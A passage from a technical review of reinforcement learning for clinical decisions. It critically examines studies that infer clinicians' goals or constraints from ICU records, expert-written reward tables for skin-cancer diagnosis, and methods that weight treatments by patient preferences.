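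The WD3QNE study used records of 17,083 MIMIC patients and held out a tenth for testing. The reward combined changes in SOFA score with 24 points for survival to 90 days or −24 for death. Estimated survival was 97.81% for WD3QNE, 97.49% for the same method without the clinician term, and 83.26% for the clinicians. On 1,500 patients from eICU, another intensive care database, it was 95.83% with the clinician term and 94.62% without it. The clinician term therefore accounts for 0.32 of the 14.55 percentage points by which WD3QNE beat the clinicians in the main test, and almost all the rest comes from other parts of the algorithm.

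Wu and colleagues estimated these survival rates rather than observing them. They first estimated each policy's expected return by off-policy evaluation, then converted it to a survival rate using a curve that relates expected return to the share of recorded patients who survived. Recorded patients with a high expected return were probably less ill to begin with, so the curve shows how survival differs between patients, not how a given patient's chances change under a different treatment.

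The conversion also depends heavily on the choice of input variables. One of the comparison algorithms had nearly the same expected return with 45 variables (20.17) as with 37 (20.20), but its estimated survival was 88.33% with 45 and 93.59% with 37. That gap is about 16 times the improvement that Wu and colleagues attribute to clinicians' expertise. Later results from Matsson and colleagues add to the doubt, since none of their four reinforcement learning policies for sepsis had an effective sample size above 20.

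In mild cases, WD3QNE can pass on clinicians' errors less obviously than cloning does. Suppose an early vasopressor helps only if doctors reduce the dose promptly, but they usually reduce it too late. The method would give the early dose a low value, because its target is calculated as if the late reduction will follow, and the policy would learn to avoid a treatment that could have worked with better follow-up. In severe cases the target no longer depends on the clinicians' next choice, but the algorithm still learns only from their records, and its estimates are least reliable for the treatments they rarely gave.

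## Inferring clinicians' goals from their decisions

A cloned policy predicts which dose a clinician would give, but not what she was trying to achieve with it. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer that goal by finding a reward function under which the clinicians' recorded decisions would be good. Researchers can then train a new policy on that reward, or read it as a description of what the clinicians wanted. The main attraction is that a goal may still apply to patients for whom the clinicians' usual decisions don't. If a hospital starts to admit sicker patients, for example, its old doses may be wrong for them, but keeping their blood pressure in a safe range is still worthwhile.

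### From decisions to a reward

Most methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

$$r(s,a)=\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(s,a)$$

One feature might be 1 whenever blood pressure is in a safe range, and another might count hours on a ventilator. The researchers choose the features, and the algorithm finds the weights $w_k$. The classic procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the features and guess a set of weights.
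2. Find the best policy under those weights by ordinary reinforcement learning.
3. Estimate how much of each feature that policy would accumulate over a patient's stay, $\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\right]$.
4. Compare these totals with the clinicians', change the weights to narrow the gap, and return to the second step.

The totals in the third step are called feature expectations. Two policies with equal feature expectations have the same return whatever the weights are, so a policy that matches the clinicians' totals does as well as they did by their own standard.

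The maximum-entropy version turns this into a probability model. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, give the usual form for a trajectory $\xi$:

$$P(\xi\mid w)=\frac{e^{w^\top\phi(\xi)}}{Z(w)}$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ gives the trajectory's feature totals, and $Z(w)$ sums the numerator over all possible trajectories. Training raises the probability of the recorded trajectories, and the gradient for each weight is the clinicians' average total for that feature minus the model's. If the clinicians' patients spent an average of 18 hours a day with blood pressure in range and the current weights imply 14, training increases the weight on blood pressure.

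The Bayesian version models each decision separately:

$$P(a\mid s,w)=\frac{e^{\alpha Q_w(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\alpha Q_w(s,a')}}$$

where $Q_w$ is the action value under the weights $w$. Multiplying these probabilities over all recorded decisions, and then by a prior for the weights, gives a relative score for every possible set of weights.

The rationality parameter $\alpha$ sets how reliably clinicians choose the better treatment. If one of two treatments has a reward one unit higher than the other, a clinician with $\alpha=0$ picks the better one half the time, one with $\alpha=1$ picks it 73% of the time, and one with $\alpha=5$ picks it more than 99% of the time. Using a single value of $\alpha$ assumes that every clinician is equally reliable with every patient. The model also assumes that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones and that mistakes are random. If doctors habitually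 give too little fluid, the model cannot represent this as a mistake, so the learned reward favors giving less fluid.

### Why many rewards fit the same decisions

A reward of zero for every state and treatment explains the clinicians' decisions, if explaining them only means making them optimal, because every policy then has a return of zero and is therefore optimal. Any other constant reward also works, as long as treatment does not affect how long the trajectory lasts.

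The probability models rule out a constant reward if clinicians clearly favour some doses, because it would give each of the 25 dose combinations in the sepsis task a probability of 4%. But other ambiguities remain. For example, doubling every weight and halving $\alpha$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so we cannot use the decisions to separate how strongly clinicians care about their goals from how carefully they choose.

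Rewards can also differ by terms that cancel out over a stay. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any score of the patient's condition that is zero once the trajectory has ended. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward at each step changes the total return by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the patient's condition at the start. The best treatment in every state and the Bayesian probabilities therefore stay the same. For example, one reward might depend on survival alone, while another also gives credit for each hourly fall in lactate (a marker of poor circulation), with a balancing term at the end of the stay. Both rewards favor the same treatments, so no number of recorded decisions could show which one the doctors had in mind.

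Choosing a short list of features removes much of this freedom, but it does so by assumption.

### The ventilation and sedation study

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, studied the same ventilation and propofol decisions as the 2020 actor-critic study described above, also in ten-minute steps. They started from the same MIMIC admissions and excluded patients ventilated for less than 24 hours and those not successfully discharged. Their demonstrations were clinicians' real decisions in the 707 remaining admissions in which doctors gave propofol. They used 566 of these admissions for training and 141 for testing.

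They based the reward terms on the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania's guidelines for removing the breathing tube. The guidelines require stable vital signs: a respiratory rate of at most 30, a heart rate of at most 130 and an arterial pH of at least 7.3. The guidelines also set three oxygenation criteria, for blood oxygen saturation, the share of oxygen in the air supplied and the pressure that the ventilator maintains in the lungs. The reward weights sum to 1.

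| Weight | What the term covers | Inferred value |
|---|---|---|
| $C_1$ | Vital signs within the stable range | 0.26 |
| $C_2$ | Penalty when a vital sign changes by more than 20% in one step | 0.06 |
| $C_3$ | Coming off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| $C_4$ | Staying off the ventilator | 0.12 |
| $C_5$ | Penalty for each oxygenation criterion the patient fails while off it | 0.08 |
| $C_6$ | Staying on the ventilator | 0.28 |
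| $C_7$ | Penalty for going back on the ventilator | 0.02 |

The researchers first tried to match feature expectations, but the procedure never converged. They blamed features that depended on length of stay and the number of intubations, which can reflect a shortage of beds or a doctor's personal style. They then switched to the Bayesian method, with no prior preference among weights. The algorithm repeatedly proposed a small change to the weights, recalculated the action values, and accepted or rejected the change depending on how well the new values fit the clinicians' decisions.

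Yu and colleagues concluded that doctors gave priority to stable vital signs and to the cost of further time on the ventilator. The second part is doubtful because they describe $C_6$ as a cost, but their printed formula adds it to the reward. Under that formula, $C_6$, the largest inferred weight, would reward the policy for leaving patients on the ventilator. Their other results fit the formula better than the description. They trained policies on three random sets of weights, each with $C_6$ lower than $C_4$, the term for staying off the ventilator. All three policies matched the clinicians' ventilation decisions less than half the time, as you would expect if the policies took patients off too readily. The finding could therefore mean either that clinicians wanted patients off the ventilator soon or that they were in no hurry to take them off.

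The main check was agreement with clinicians on the test admissions. The policy trained on the inferred weights matched 53.9% of their combined choices, and a policy trained with all seven weights equal matched 53.5%. Policies trained on the random weights matched only 14.1% to 23.5%, so the clinicians' decisions do rule out some rewards. But the decisions barely distinguish the inferred weights from equal ones, even though the inferred $C_6$ is 14 times as large as the inferred $C_7$. The inferred-weight and equal-weight policies also both relied most on age, heart rate and respiratory rate, so this pattern is not evidence for the inferred weights over equal ones either.

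Agreement on ventilation was 99.7%, but this is as easy to reach as it was in the 2020 study. Agreement on sedation was 54.2%.

They also divided the test patients into groups, calling the data "expert" if the patient needed only one intubation and passed the breathing trials before coming off the ventilator. Agreement on sedation was 44.5% for these patients, 48.5% for those intubated once who failed a breathing trial, and 63.4% for those intubated more than once. So the inferred reward fit the supposedly worse decisions best. Yu and colleagues suggest that non-experts' goals are easier to infer because those goals are further from the true ones. A simpler possibility is that patients who need several intubations stay longer and so contribute more ten-minute steps to the training data. The labels are also questionable, since a failed breathing trial may reflect the patient's lungs rather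 than the doctor's judgement.

The paper concludes that the method improved the control of vital signs and reduced reintubations. But its reported results measure agreement with clinicians, so they don't show either improvement.

### Vasopressors and sepsis from fixed records

The third step of the classic procedure is the hard one in medicine, because it asks what would happen to patients under a policy nobody has followed. Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, estimate feature expectations from old records alone. They use the fact that these totals satisfy a recursion much like the one for action values:

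$$\mu^\pi(s,a)=\phi(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mu^\pi(s',a')\right],\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')$$

A neural network learns the totals from recorded transitions. The algorithm then looks for the smallest weights that make the clinicians' totals score higher than those of every earlier candidate policy by a margin. It trains a new policy on those weights and repeats the process, which usually took fewer than five rounds.

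The estimates are reliable only for policies close to the clinicians', since the records contain little about other policies. The researchers therefore started from an imitation policy trained to predict both the clinician's dose and the patient's next state. Without this starting point, the method did not converge on the sepsis data.

The study applied its method to 17,898 sepsis patients in MIMIC, with five levels of vasopressor and fluids treated as part of the state. On held-out patients, the policy trained on the inferred reward chose the clinicians' dose level 79% of the time, against 39% and 36% for two earlier batch methods given the same start. The imitation policy alone reached 80%. This is a fair result for the reward, because a reward that can almost reproduce the imitation policy must capture much of what drives the doses. The study does not report how often a rule of never giving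 vasopressors would have matched the clinicians, which would be a useful comparison because low doses are so common in this task.

Lee and colleagues then plotted the reward against patients' measurements. The reward was higher for a high dose than for no dose when blood pressure was low, heart rate was high or the platelet count was low, and clinical experts found these patterns sensible. The blood pressure pattern plausibly reflects a goal clinicians had, but the platelet pattern probably doesn't, because vasopressors do not treat a low platelet count. Patients in severe septic shock tend to have few platelets and to need vasopressors, so the reward can reflect this association even if no doctor based a dose on the platelet count.

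Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, combined inferred weights with features chosen for their link to death. Their data covered 14,012 MIMIC patients, 14.5% of whom died, in one-hour steps. Some features came from sepsis guidelines and tracked changes in SOFA score, a quicker version of that score, mean blood pressure and lactate. A component called a mini-tree searched the records for the measurements that mattered most for mortality and selected the partial pressure of oxygen in the blood and prothrombin time, which measures how long blood takes to clot. A Bayesian inverse method then adjusted the weights while a deep Q-network learned the policy.

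Yu and Huang tried seven combinations of features. The best, which used blood pressure, lactate and the two mini-tree measurements, had an estimated mortality of 11.3%, compared with 14.5% for the clinicians. Using all six features gave 12.2%, the two mini-tree measurements alone gave 14.7%, and blood pressure and lactate alone gave 17.2%. These are retrospective estimates, made by converting expected returns into mortality with a curve fitted to past patients. That curve has the same weakness as the one in the WD3QNE study.

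It is also unclear whose goals this reward represents. I think it probably doesn't represent the clinicians' goals, since the mini-tree selected two of its features because they predicted death. The learned policies generally gave about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than the clinicians did, so if the reward did capture what the clinicians wanted, they were overdosing patients on a large scale by their own standards. The feature definitions add to the doubt, because a rise in lactate or prothrombin time enters the formula with a positive sign, although both are usually bad. Sensible weights for these features would have to be negative, but the paper does not list the learned weights.

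### Inferring limits instead of goals

Doctors' decisions may reflect limits as well as goals. A doctor may want to raise blood pressure quickly but never double a vasopressor dose within an hour. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning takes the reward as given and infers which trajectories clinicians treat as off limits. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, build on a likelihood of this form:

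$$P(\tau\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}\,\mathbb{I}_C(\tau)}{Z}$$

$R(\tau)$ is the trajectory's known reward, and $\mathbb{I}_C(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory respects the constraints and 0 if not. The parameter $\beta$ plays the same role as $\alpha$ above. If a course of treatment would earn a high reward but clinicians never follow it, the model classifies it as violating a constraint.

The method needs examples of violations, which the records don't label. Fang and colleagues trained a model to imitate both the clinicians' decisions and the patients' responses, then used it to generate courses of treatment with an unrealistically high reward. They treated these as violations and trained a cost function to be low on the clinicians' trajectories and high on the generated ones. The cost function uses the whole treatment history because doctors often treat patients in the same current state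 differently if their histories differ.

In a test on MIMIC sepsis records, physicians gave more than 0.75 µg of vasopressor per kg per minute in 2.27% of cases, while an unconstrained learned policy did so in 7.44%. The unconstrained policy also changed the dose by more than 0.75 between steps 21% of the time, compared with 2.45% for physicians. With the inferred constraints, both of the learned policy's rates fell to zero.

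The highest dose that the constrained policy ever gave was 0.11, near the bottom of the 0.1 to 0.2 range that Fang and colleagues call typical, even for patients to whom physicians gave seven times as much. They describe the policy as not overly conservative, unlike the policy under a hand-written constraint, which gave no vasopressor at all. But physicians exceed the policy's limit so often that it can hardly be the one they were following.

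Their main outcome measure also favours low doses. They took equal numbers of patients who survived and who died, then calculated the percentage of survivors among the half whose actual doses were closest to the policy's. Chance would give 50%. The constrained policy scored 60.0%, the same policy without constraints scored 58.9%, and the unconstrained policy described above scored 51.2%. Patients who needed little vasopressor were generally less ill, so a policy that recommends low doses will match more survivors whether or not its doses help. Standard off-policy estimators gave conflicting results, with the constrained policy ranking best of ten on weighted importance sampling and worst on another estimator.

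Shah and colleagues show a more basic problem using a small grid world with two simulated experts, one who preferred walking on grass and one who preferred rocks. Neither could enter water. From 20 unlabelled routes, their method separated the two sets of preferences and correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked as forbidden ordinary squares that neither expert had visited. A treatment may likewise be missing from hospital records because it is dangerous, because the pharmacy did not stock it, or because nobody thought of it. Many offline methods exclude rarely used treatments. This has much the same effect on the policy as inferring that the treatments are forbidden, but it does not require assuming that clinicians thought them unsafe.

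### When the reason is missing from the record

Suppose 100 patients with low blood pressure have the same recorded state. In 70 of them, the doctor hears crackles in the lungs, which the database does not record. Crackles are a sign that fluid is building up there, so she withholds fluid from these patients and gives it to the other 30. Fluid helps each of those 30 by 2 units and would harm each of the 70 by 3, so all 100 decisions are right.

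In the data, the clinician gives fluid to 30% of apparently identical patients. With $\alpha=1$, and ignoring later steps, the Bayesian model sets the value of fluid relative to no fluid at $\ln(0.30/0.70)\approx-0.85$. This implies that she mildly prefers not to give fluid and acts against that preference 30% of the time.

A policy trained to maximise this reward withholds fluid from everyone, including the 30 patients who need it. A cloned policy that drew treatments at random in the recorded proportions would at least give fluid to some of them. The inferred reward would also do more harm in a hospital where only 10% of such patients have crackles, because the policy would still withhold fluid from everyone.

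Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to estimate how large this problem could be in a given dataset. They assume that the clinicians' decisions were close to optimal, and ask how little extra information would make them look that way. Their method first fits one reward $\bar r$ to all patients in the usual way. It then freezes that reward and gives each patient $n$ a personal adjustment:

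$$r_n(x,a)=\bar r(x,a)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\kappa(x,\mu_k)\,z_{n,k,a}$$

Here $x$ is the recorded state, and $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ are reference points among the recorded states. The function $\kappa$ is 1 when the patient's state is at a reference point and falls towards 0 further away, so each number $z_{n,k,a}$ makes treatment $a$ more or less attractive for that patient near one reference point. A penalty keeps these numbers as small as possible. Their average total size measures how much information may be missing.

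This worked well in simulations. The size was about 1.2 when a simulated traveller had one hidden reason for turning left or right, and 2.7 when there were two independent hidden reasons. In a simulator of chemotherapy for a brain tumour, the size rose from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's state.

They then used 1,684 real intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the database, in which clinicians treated low blood pressure with a vasopressor, a fluid bolus, both or neither.

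| Information given to the method | Agreement, shared reward only | Agreement with adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

Adding uninformative measurements hardly changed the estimate, while adding the full record reduced it by more than half, as should happen if it measures missing information. The remaining 5.63 is an estimate of how much the clinicians would have had to know beyond the full record.

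The high agreement in the third column is less impressive given how flexible the method is. With 30 reference points and four treatments, each stay has 120 adjustable numbers, while the average stay contains only about 59 decisions. The penalty limits this freedom, but the method could still fit decisions that had no good reason behind them. In the crackles example, it would give opposite adjustments to the patients who received fluid and those who did not, even if the doctor had chosen at random.

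Benac and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to decide whether to trust the record or the doctors, and they choose the doctors. The size therefore shows how much information must be missing if the clinicians were right, but it doesn't show whether they were right. A large value is still a good reason to collect better data or use methods designed for hidden confounding before training a policy.

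### Comparing care between groups of patients

Inferred intent could also help detect unequal treatment. Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, describe a way to do this for sepsis. They learn a policy from one group's care, by cloning, adversarial imitation or inverse reinforcement learning. They then apply it to another group's records and measure how far its recommendations are from the treatment those patients received. For example, a model trained on men's care could estimate what women would have received if doctors had treated them like men with the same recorded measurements. The same comparison works for patients treated before and after a change in national guidelines.

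The data cover 9,306 sepsis admissions from MIMIC-IV and 54,594 patients from the Mass General Brigham hospitals in New England, all treated by practising clinicians. The second dataset starts when patients arrive at the emergency department, so it can include decisions made before intensive care.

Comparing treatments rather than reward weights matters because, in the 2019 ventilation study, two very different sets of weights led to almost the same agreement with clinicians. If one set had come from men's records and the other from women's, a researcher might have reported a difference in doctors' goals even though the care differed little.

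Differences in treatment are also hard to interpret. If women with sepsis more often had some unrecorded reason to receive less fluid, the comparison would show a gap even though every decision was fair. The comparison could also hide part of an inequality. If doctors ordered fewer lactate tests for one group, those patients' recorded states would look less alarming, and a model that relies on those states would recommend less treatment for them. A gap is best treated as a reason to review individual cases.

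### Describing goals and endorsing them

A reward inferred from clinicians' decisions can describe their behaviour accurately and still be a bad goal for a treatment policy. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (2026) notes that inverse reinforcement learning assumes decisions are near-optimal and reflect a coherent goal. A researcher who only wants to understand clinicians can relax the assumption of near-optimality and treat the inferred reward as a model of their behaviour, mistakes included. Training a treatment policy on that reward, however, relies heavily on the decisions being near-optimal.

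The bed shortages in the 2019 study illustrate the difference. If doctors sometimes take patients off the ventilator early because others are waiting, an accurate account of their goals includes freeing beds. A hospital manager might want to act on that information, but a policy trained on the same reward would learn to free beds even in a hospital with plenty of them. Yu and colleagues nevertheless suggest using their inferred weights to design new treatment protocols.

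Better demonstrations would narrow the gap between a reward that describes what clinicians do and one they would endorse. Later sections explain methods that rank the demonstrations before inferring a reward or extrapolate beyond the best of them. Clinicians can also inspect the reward directly. In Lee and colleagues' study, experts confirmed that the inferred patterns were sensible, but their agreement mainly shows that the reward resembled ordinary practice. Whether a policy should pursue that reward is a separate question, which experts can answer more easily when the reward has a few named terms, such as hours on the ventilator, whose weights they can dispute.

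## Rewards written by experts and weighted by patients

Clinicians can also write the reward function themselves, which avoids guessing their goals from their decisions. They have to put numbers on things they usually weigh by judgement, such as how many unnecessary operations they would accept to catch one more cancer. Changing those numbers can change the best decision for the same patient.

### How a penalty moves a decision

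Suppose a patient has a dark spot that is either a melanoma, the skin cancer with the highest mortality, or a harmless mole. The doctor can remove it or leave it. A dermatologist scores both correct decisions as 0, removing a harmless mole as −1 and missing a melanoma as −4. If the probability of melanoma is $p$, removal has an expected reward of $-(1-p)$ and leaving the spot has an expected reward of $-4p$. Removal is better when $p$ is above 20%. For any penalty $M$ for a missed melanoma, the threshold is

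$$p^*=\frac{1}{1+M}$$

| Penalty for a missed melanoma | Remove if the probability exceeds | Decision at a probability of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | leave |
| 4 | 20% | leave |
| 9 | 10% | remove |
| 19 | 5% | remove |

Only the ratio of the two penalties matters, so an expert who can't put a number on the harm of a missed melanoma may find it easier to say how many harmless moles she would remove to avoid missing one. If she says nine, the penalty for missing a melanoma is nine times the penalty for removing a harmless mole, and the threshold for removal is a 10% probability of melanoma.

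The same ratio can also be used to evaluate past decisions. *Challenges for Opticians in Evaluating Small Pigmented Choroidal Lesions*, a study of possible melanomas inside the eye, calculates net benefit as the proportion of true positives minus a weighted proportion of false positives. At a threshold of 10%, a false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive, and at 50% it counts equally. The net benefit of opticians' and optometrists' referral judgements was 0.1 at the 10% threshold and −0.4 at the 50% threshold.

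With more diagnoses and more options, the expert fills in a larger table. If $R(d,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ when the true diagnosis is $d$, the best action for a patient with findings $x$ is

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_d P(d\mid x)\,R(d,a)$$

A program that always picks the most probable diagnosis is in effect using a table in which every mistake costs the same.

### The skin-cancer study

Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues tested a table of this kind in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* (2023). They first trained an ordinary supervised model on 10,015 skin images covering seven diagnoses: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, a precancerous condition and four benign ones. On 1,511 separate images, its average accuracy was 77.8%, but it recognised only 61.4% of melanomas (its sensitivity for melanoma).

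Three dermatologists, all authors of the paper, then agreed on a reward for each combination of true and predicted diagnosis, with penalties that depended on the type of cancer. The researchers used this table to train a second model by deep Q-learning:

1. The network receives the image features and the seven probabilities from the supervised model.
2. It estimates an action value for each diagnosis and usually picks the highest, but sometimes tries a random one.
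3. The program looks up the reward for that choice in the dermatologists' table.
4. It stores the result, and updates the network from a sample of stored results.

The task is diagnosis rather than a long course of treatment, so calling a spot a mole does not change the next image. The researchers found that the number of images in a training episode had little effect on performance. The task also avoids the main difficulty of learning from hospital records, because the true diagnosis of each training image is known and the program can try any answer and get the correct reward.

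With the reward table, the model's sensitivity for melanoma rose to 79.5% (95% interval 73.5% to 85.6%). It detected about 31 more of the 171 melanomas in the test set, most of which the supervised model had classified as moles. Sensitivity for basal cell carcinoma also rose, from 79.4% to 87.1%.

Average accuracy rose slightly to 79.2%, but the number of misclassified images also rose, from 298 to 333. Both can happen if average accuracy gives each diagnosis equal weight, since 60% of the images were moles. A table that penalises a missed cancer more than a false alarm would be expected to produce more mistakes overall. The second model was also less certain of its answers, particularly the wrong ones, which Barata and colleagues count as a reduction in overconfidence.

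They then tested whether the model helped doctors. In an online study, 89 dermatologists diagnosed test images in batches of ten, first alone and then with the probabilities from one of the two models. The dermatologists also chose whether to dismiss the spot, monitor it, treat it locally or remove it.

| Dermatologists' decisions | Without AI | With supervised model | With reward-trained model |
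|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 68.0% | 75.3% | 79.9% |
| Melanomas recognised | 62.4% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Best management chosen | 57.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| Best management chosen for melanoma | 70.1% | 73.4% | 86.4% |

Some of the improvement over working alone may come from looking at the image a second time. The last two columns are a fairer comparison because doctors had a second look in both. The reward-trained model still did better on all four measures. The gain in correct diagnoses could well be smaller in a clinic. Each batch had two melanomas and only three moles, so a model that leans towards melanoma had few chances to raise a false alarm. The study also used stored images, so it measured doctors' decisions rather than what happened to patients.

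### Applying the same values without retraining

If a model's probabilities are accurate, the formula above is enough to choose an action without training a second model. Barata and colleagues tested something close to this by asking experienced dermatologists for probability thresholds as well as reward tables, and ten gave complete answers.

In the simplest test, the only options were to remove the spot or dismiss it. Choosing the more probable class led to the removal of 68.4% of melanomas. Applying the experts' thresholds to the unchanged supervised model raised this to 85.4%, and reinforcement learning with the experts' rewards raised it to 82.5%. The difference between these two results was not statistically significant.

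The second test used all seven diagnoses and added local treatment as an option. Of 307 cancers and precancerous spots, the approach based on the most probable diagnosis mismanaged 21.8%, reinforcement learning 13.4% and the thresholds 5.2%. These figures exclude unnecessary treatment of benign spots, but they are no reason to prefer reinforcement learning.

The program did better in the third test, which covered 524 high-risk patients with 7,375 spots, including 55 early melanomas. It could now recommend monitoring, and training maximised the total reward across all of a patient's spots.

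| Method | Melanomas removed | Patients with more than three benign spots removed |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable class | 5 | 2 |
| Experts' median thresholds | 14 | 13 |
| Experts' lowest thresholds | 27 | 98 |
| Reinforcement learning | 34 | 23 |

The reinforcement learning model would also have monitored another 11 melanomas, but with them 3,045 benign spots. It had other advantages besides the reward table. The researchers scaled each spot's features by the average for that patient, so the model could respond to a mole that looked unlike the others. They also trained it on patients from this high-risk group, but trained the supervised model on a different dataset. A threshold method with the same information might have closed some of the gap.

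Barata and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning is not necessarily the best way to apply expert preferences, and that thresholds are more practical in that they need no retraining. A hospital that wants to be more cautious about melanoma can change a threshold the same day. Later work on this task has also looked for alternatives to writing the reward table by hand. *gPSRM* (2024) proposes designing the reward from data, which saves the experts' time but makes it less clear whose judgement the numbers represent.

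### How much the wording of the goal matters

Over a longer course of treatment, experts must choose what to reward as well as how much. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried three versions of the goal for patients with low blood pressure. Their data covered 15,653 intensive care stays from MIMIC, divided into one-hour steps. The options were no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or both fluids and vasopressors.

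| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Survival | 1 if the patient survives for 30 days, 0 if not |
| Risk of death | At each step, minus the death rate among similar patients who received the same treatment |
| Blood pressure | At each step, from −1 to 0, with lower pressure scoring worse; −1 for death |

Survival is closest to what doctors want. The other two rewards give earlier feedback, but the risk reward is vulnerable to hidden confounding.

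Zhang and colleagues describe the three policies as "slightly different but largely similar". They differed most clearly for patients with borderline low blood pressure and otherwise unremarkable measurements. The policy based on the blood pressure reward favoured vasopressors, alone or with fluids, as the clinicians did, while the other two favoured no treatment. The clinicians may have been responding to the blood pressure reading rather than the patient's overall condition, but they may also have noticed something that the database doesn't record.

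The method partly explains the general similarity. The policy could choose only in 19 groups of similar patients in which clinicians had given different treatments, and only among treatments that clinicians had used reasonably often. Elsewhere it followed usual practice. All three rewards also penalised death in some way. The result suggests that rewording a goal can have little effect on a tightly restricted policy, but it doesn't show how a less restricted policy would behave, or what would happen if the goals really conflicted.

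Less restricted policies can depend more on how the reward is defined. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) used records of 1,118 Dutch intensive care admissions for COVID-19 to train policies for setting ventilators. Their reward combined interim terms for gas exchange with a final term based on death, length of stay and where the patient went after hospital. Nobody knew the right balance between the interim and final terms, so the researchers used six weightings, from 0.25 to 8.

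Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 performed well in retrospective estimates under the weighting used to train them. When the researchers re-scored these under the other five weightings, 44% did poorly. Some of these failures may reflect chance, because the top eighth of so many uncertain estimates will include some that are high by luck. Still, a policy is hard to recommend if it looks good under only one of several defensible weightings.

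In the skin-cancer study, changing the reward table made little difference or gave worse results. That is reassuring about small adjustments, but calling a result "worse" requires a standard, which also contains a judgement about which mistakes matter most. The next section describes letting clinicians compare whole patient courses instead of writing numbers, which is easier for them but still leaves open whose judgement to use.

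### Whose trade-off it is

The experts in these studies were doctors or researchers, and Barata and colleagues list the lack of patients' preferences as a limitation. In interviews for *User and Developer Views on Using AI Technologies*, patients and general practitioners cared mainly about accuracy for melanoma, while dermatologists stressed the need to diagnose all types of skin lesion. These groups might therefore fill in a reward table differently. All three also found it hard to say where the line between benign and malignant should be.

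Patients with the same disease can also have different preferences. Someone with epilepsy may accept a drug that makes her drowsy if it controls her seizures well enough for her to drive. A student with epilepsy who doesn't need to drive may prefer a drug that causes less drowsiness, even if it controls seizures less well. A single reward function would set the same treatment goal for both.

Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, replace the fixed trade-off with one estimated for each patient. They score efficacy as $F$ and toxicity as $S$, with higher values better for both, and combine them as

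$$U=\Phi(H)\,F+\{1-\Phi(H)\}\,S$$

Here $H$ is the patient's underlying preference, and $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, converts it to a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose drug A scores 8 for efficacy and 3 for toxicity, while drug B scores 5 and 7. A patient with $H=0$ gives both outcomes equal weight, so B scores higher overall, 6.0 to 5.5. A patient with $H=1$ gives efficacy a weight of 0.84, so A scores higher, 7.2 to 5.3.

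The method estimates $H$ from a questionnaire, using a model of how likely patients with different preferences are to give each answer. In one simulation, the chance of answering yes to the most informative question rose from 16% at $H=-1$ to 99% at $H=1$. For the least informative question it rose only from 56% to 64%, so the answer is little help in estimating what the patient wants. The algorithm then calculates each patient's utility and grows a decision tree for each treatment stage, working backwards from the last. Preferences can change between stages, for example after a patient experiences side effects.

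Zhong and Wang tested this only on simulated patients with simulated answers. With 300 patients and two treatments, the method chose the best treatment for 87.1% of them, compared with 70.6% for a 2018 method that also used patient preferences. With 1,000 patients, the figures were 96.6% and 77.3%. With two stages and three treatments at each, it chose correctly at both stages for 82% to 92% of 1,000 patients, and did best when the true rule was a decision tree.

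These results are weaker evidence about personal preferences than they seem. In the two-treatment simulation, the best treatment depended on two patient characteristics, and the researchers set the drug effects so that it was always worth one unit more, whatever the patient's preference. Two patients with identical characteristics and opposite priorities therefore had the same best treatment. Preferences affect how the method learns the tree, but the tree sorts patients by their characteristics, not their questionnaire answers. At the first decision it would give those two patients the same drug, so the student and the driver could still get the same prescription.

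The formula that converts answers into weights is another assumption. Yes-or-no answers to a questionnaire may show that one patient cares more about efficacy than another does, but they don't show how much toxicity either would accept for a given benefit, so the formula sets that trade-off. The method also needs the usual assumption of no hidden confounding, which must hold for both outcomes.

### When patients and clinicians disagree

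Patients and clinicians may also want different things from the same treatment. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* cites a choice experiment on cholesterol-lowering drugs in which both groups considered six attributes. Patients ranked how they took the drug and how often they took it just below avoiding liver damage, while providers ranked those two attributes last. A model trained on pooled answers would average the two sets of priorities and hide the disagreement.

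The PiPrO study keeps the perspectives separate, then combines them with an adjustable weight. It uses 10,000 synthetic scenarios, each with one true outcome, such as whether a patient takes a medicine as prescribed. The language model Llama 3.1 supplies two numerical representations of every scenario, one from the community's viewpoint and one from the physician's. A shared network turns these into scores $c$ and $p$, and the prediction depends on

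$$\alpha c+(1-\alpha)p$$

A value of $\alpha$ near 1 favours the community, and one near 0 favours physicians. The program learns $\alpha$ by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for agreeing with labels from the two groups. All the labels are simulated. Community labels are plentiful but randomly wrong at a chosen rate, while physician labels are scarce and biased towards a prediction that the patient will take the medicine.

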